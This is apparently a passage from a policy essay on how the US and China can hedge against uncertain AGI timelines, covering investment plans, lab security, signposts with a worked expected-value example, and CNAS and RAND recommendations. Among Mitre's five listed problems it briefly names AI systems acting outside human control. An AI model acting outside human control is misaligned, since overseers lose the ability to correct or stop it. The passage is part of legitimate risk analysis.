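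AI may differ from electricity because it could help design its own successors. If it automates AI research, the most important adopter is the lab itself, which can use its own model without help from hospitals or factories. A good enough model would also make adoption easier for everyone else. Companies took decades to redesign their factories around electric motors, partly because people had to work out how. A machine that could do a professional's job could work out much of this for them, so a country that had neglected diffusion might catch up quickly once it had AGI.

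The evidence from 2026 gives this reply some support. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, while JPMorganChase reported in May that the productivity gains needed to justify the investment had not yet appeared in national economies. For now, AI may be most useful to the people who build it. But automated researchers can't build power stations or persuade a general to change tactics, so the argument holds much better for software than for most of what makes a country strong.

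Specialists also disagree about whether anyone could keep a lead in frontier AI. Hal Brands, who edited *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), argues that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". In a review of the book, Alnajar contrasts this with the chapter by Mark Leonard, who predicts that AI will become a commodity and first movers will lose their advantage. Alnajar notes that Brands himself says first movers are "eventually overtaken". If so, American advantage would provide only temporary stability, but that would still be valuable if the dangerous period is short.

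Much of the spending can serve both plans. A data centre that trains a model this year can run it for customers next year, and a power station is useful in either case. The plans conflict where buildings and equipment suit only one of them. Webster notes that training favours enormous sites built wherever there is electricity, while serving customers favours smaller sites near those customers. A country that builds too many training sites can't later move them closer to customers.

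The US government also has less choice than the debate suggests, because it does not own the labs. Webster puts federal spending on AI research and development at $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about 200 times as much in 2026, or $650 billion, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress. The country as a whole is therefore already investing heavily in frontier AI. If a mixed plan is best for the country, most public money should go to what the companies neglect, such as getting AI to work in government offices and the armed forces. A CNAS commentary of July 2025 likewise says that careful, evidence-based plans for adopting AI are missing.

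### Steps worth taking under any date

A government has reason to improve security at the labs whether AGI is near or far off. Good security stops a rival from stealing the lead if AGI is near, and even if it is far off, security protects valuable trade secrets and keeps models that are good at hacking away from criminals. It slows researchers down somewhat, but losing a leading model would do much more harm. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller adds that protecting facilities may also deter attacks on them, because a rival would think an attack less likely to succeed.

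Governments also need people who can judge what the labs tell them. METR and Anthropic read some of the same internal evidence differently, and a ministry without its own experts would have to rely on someone else's judgment. Experts take years to recruit, so governments need to start before they know when they will need them. In the meantime, the experts could help buy and test software.

Channels to allies and rivals take little effort to keep open. Allies can close loopholes in export controls that America can't close alone, and the new channel to Beijing for AI incidents would be useful whenever AGI arrives. Webster adds steps that he thinks make sense in every scenario: closer cooperation between AI companies and the security services, access to skilled workers from abroad, a broad approach to energy, and care with tariffs on AI-related goods from trusted partners, because those tariffs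 raise American companies' costs.

Other supposedly safe steps are riskier than they look. Marsh warns in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first but fail when someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster work on tools for verifying agreements, which would help almost regardless of when AGI arrives. But it also includes extending America's lead over China, to gain time for managing the risks and leverage in negotiations. That could cause a lot of regret if it convinced Beijing that America was racing and AGI then turned out to be decades away.

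Mitre's testimony lists five problems that a strategy should address:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind
- gradual shifts in economic and military power
- amateurs who use AI to make dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act outside human control
- instability caused by the competition itself

Officials who disagree about timing can still use the five problems to compare plans, because none of the problems requires a date. A frontier-first plan might protect a country against a rival's wonder weapon while making the competition less stable. A diffusion-first plan prepares it for gradual shifts in power but may give more amateurs access to capable tools. Mitre has warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Even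 lab security can have this effect, because hiding work from thieves also hides it from a nervous rival, who may then assume the worst.

### Signposts

A country with a mixed plan can revise it using signposts, which are measurable events agreed beforehand to trigger a change. Agreeing beforehand matters because people tend to explain away evidence that would force them to do something expensive. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that intelligence agencies track how fast the frontier advances, how quickly rivals copy new capabilities, and how Chinese investment shifts. The events and responses below are illustrative.

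| Signpost | Change of plan | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find that two labs have each doubled their pace of progress for six months | Move money and security staff to the frontier, and open urgent talks with Beijing | The labs control the evidence |
| A Chinese lab matches the best American model using only Chinese chips | Rethink limits on chip sales but keep those on chip-making equipment | The lab may have used foreign chips secretly |
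| Rivals copy each major new capability within three months | Spend less on staying ahead and more on defences and adoption | A copy may do well on tests and badly at real work |
| Models make little progress on long tasks for 18 months | Move subsidies from training to adoption | A lab may be holding back a better model |

The main objection is that the signposts may appear too late. Webster warns of delays in recognising AI progress, and CNAS thinks AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable". RAND's Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". A signpost is useful only if it leaves a government enough time to respond. If passing a law and securing a large data centre takes 18 months, a signpost that appears six months before AGI comes a year too late.

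Governments can respond by setting the trigger earlier, but that produces more false alarms. To see the trade-off in the worked example, suppose a country follows the mixed plan and gives early AGI a 20% chance. Its signpost appears in 70% of the cases where AGI is coming early and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. Switching to frontier first gains 15 points when the alarm is right, because starting late yields 75 instead of 80, and loses 20 when the alarm is false. The average gain is 0.2 × 0.7 × 15 = 2.1 points and the average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, so following the signpost is only just worth it.

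If the warning came so late that switching gained only 5 points, the average gain would fall to 0.7, and the country would do better to ignore it. If instead the country could mostly undo its response to a false alarm, losing 5 points rather than 20, the average loss would fall to 0.4. A government should therefore respond to early signposts with reversible steps, such as reserving computing time or sending evaluators into labs, and save a crash programme for stronger evidence.

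Secrecy is harder to deal with, especially in Chinese labs, whose records Washington can't demand. Public signposts are also risky because a rival can read them. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. If Washington announced that American labs had passed a threshold on the way to AGI, officials in Beijing who feared a permanent defeat might decide they had to act soon. A government could keep its triggers secret, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ignored them.

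### Washington's advisers and Beijing's hedge

CNAS published nine recommendations in August 2026, and several are hedges against not knowing when AGI will arrive. It wants Washington to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, and to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds as signposts. It also recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

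CNAS's riskiest recommendation is an exercise to test when and how America might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would cost little and might show officials that every option is bad. But if Beijing learned of the exercise, it could see it as preparation for an attack. CNAS also wants to keep American technology from helping China while opening diplomatic channels with Beijing. It argues that policymakers can't resolve the tension between rivalry and coordination, so they must manage it.

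Mitre's testimony gives officials a way to judge a strategy. CNAS's list of recommended actions is mostly compatible with it but puts more weight on competing with China. CNAS's proposals to limit the reach of "authoritarian digital infrastructure" and offer other countries democratic alternatives would matter most if AI spread slowly and countries competed for customers over many years.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) sets out the RAND plan that depends least on a date. America would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race or slow it. Frelinger and Mueller's model is the Cold War, when similar measures helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry. The plan has low regret if a country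 can survive coming second. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests that America and China both could, though he is less confident about countries without them. But resilience would fail if superintelligence could defeat any defence, which is the case that those who want to sprint fear most.

Beijing is also hedging. It puts most of its effort into spreading the use of AI and building a domestic chip supply, while exploring AGI cautiously and leaving a few companies to pursue it. According to JPMorganChase, the US government is betting that countries win at AI by having the most capable models, while China's is betting on widespread use.

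In the worked example, China's approach is closest to diffusion first, which does best if AGI comes late and worst if it comes early. Beijing can reduce that risk by following fast, since its labs are only months behind and good at learning from American models. But this works only while copying is easy. If an intelligence explosion began inside a secretive American lab, Chinese labs would have less to copy and far fewer chips to catch up with. Beijing made this weakness worse by limiting imports of the H200, giving up computing power that would have helped it before 2030 in return for a chip industry that may not bring benefits until well after.

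Both countries would also find it hard to change course. Washington could not easily shift America towards diffusion, because private investors decide where most of the money goes. Beijing has more power to redirect its companies towards the frontier, but Chinese chipmakers don't yet know how to make all the chips this would require.
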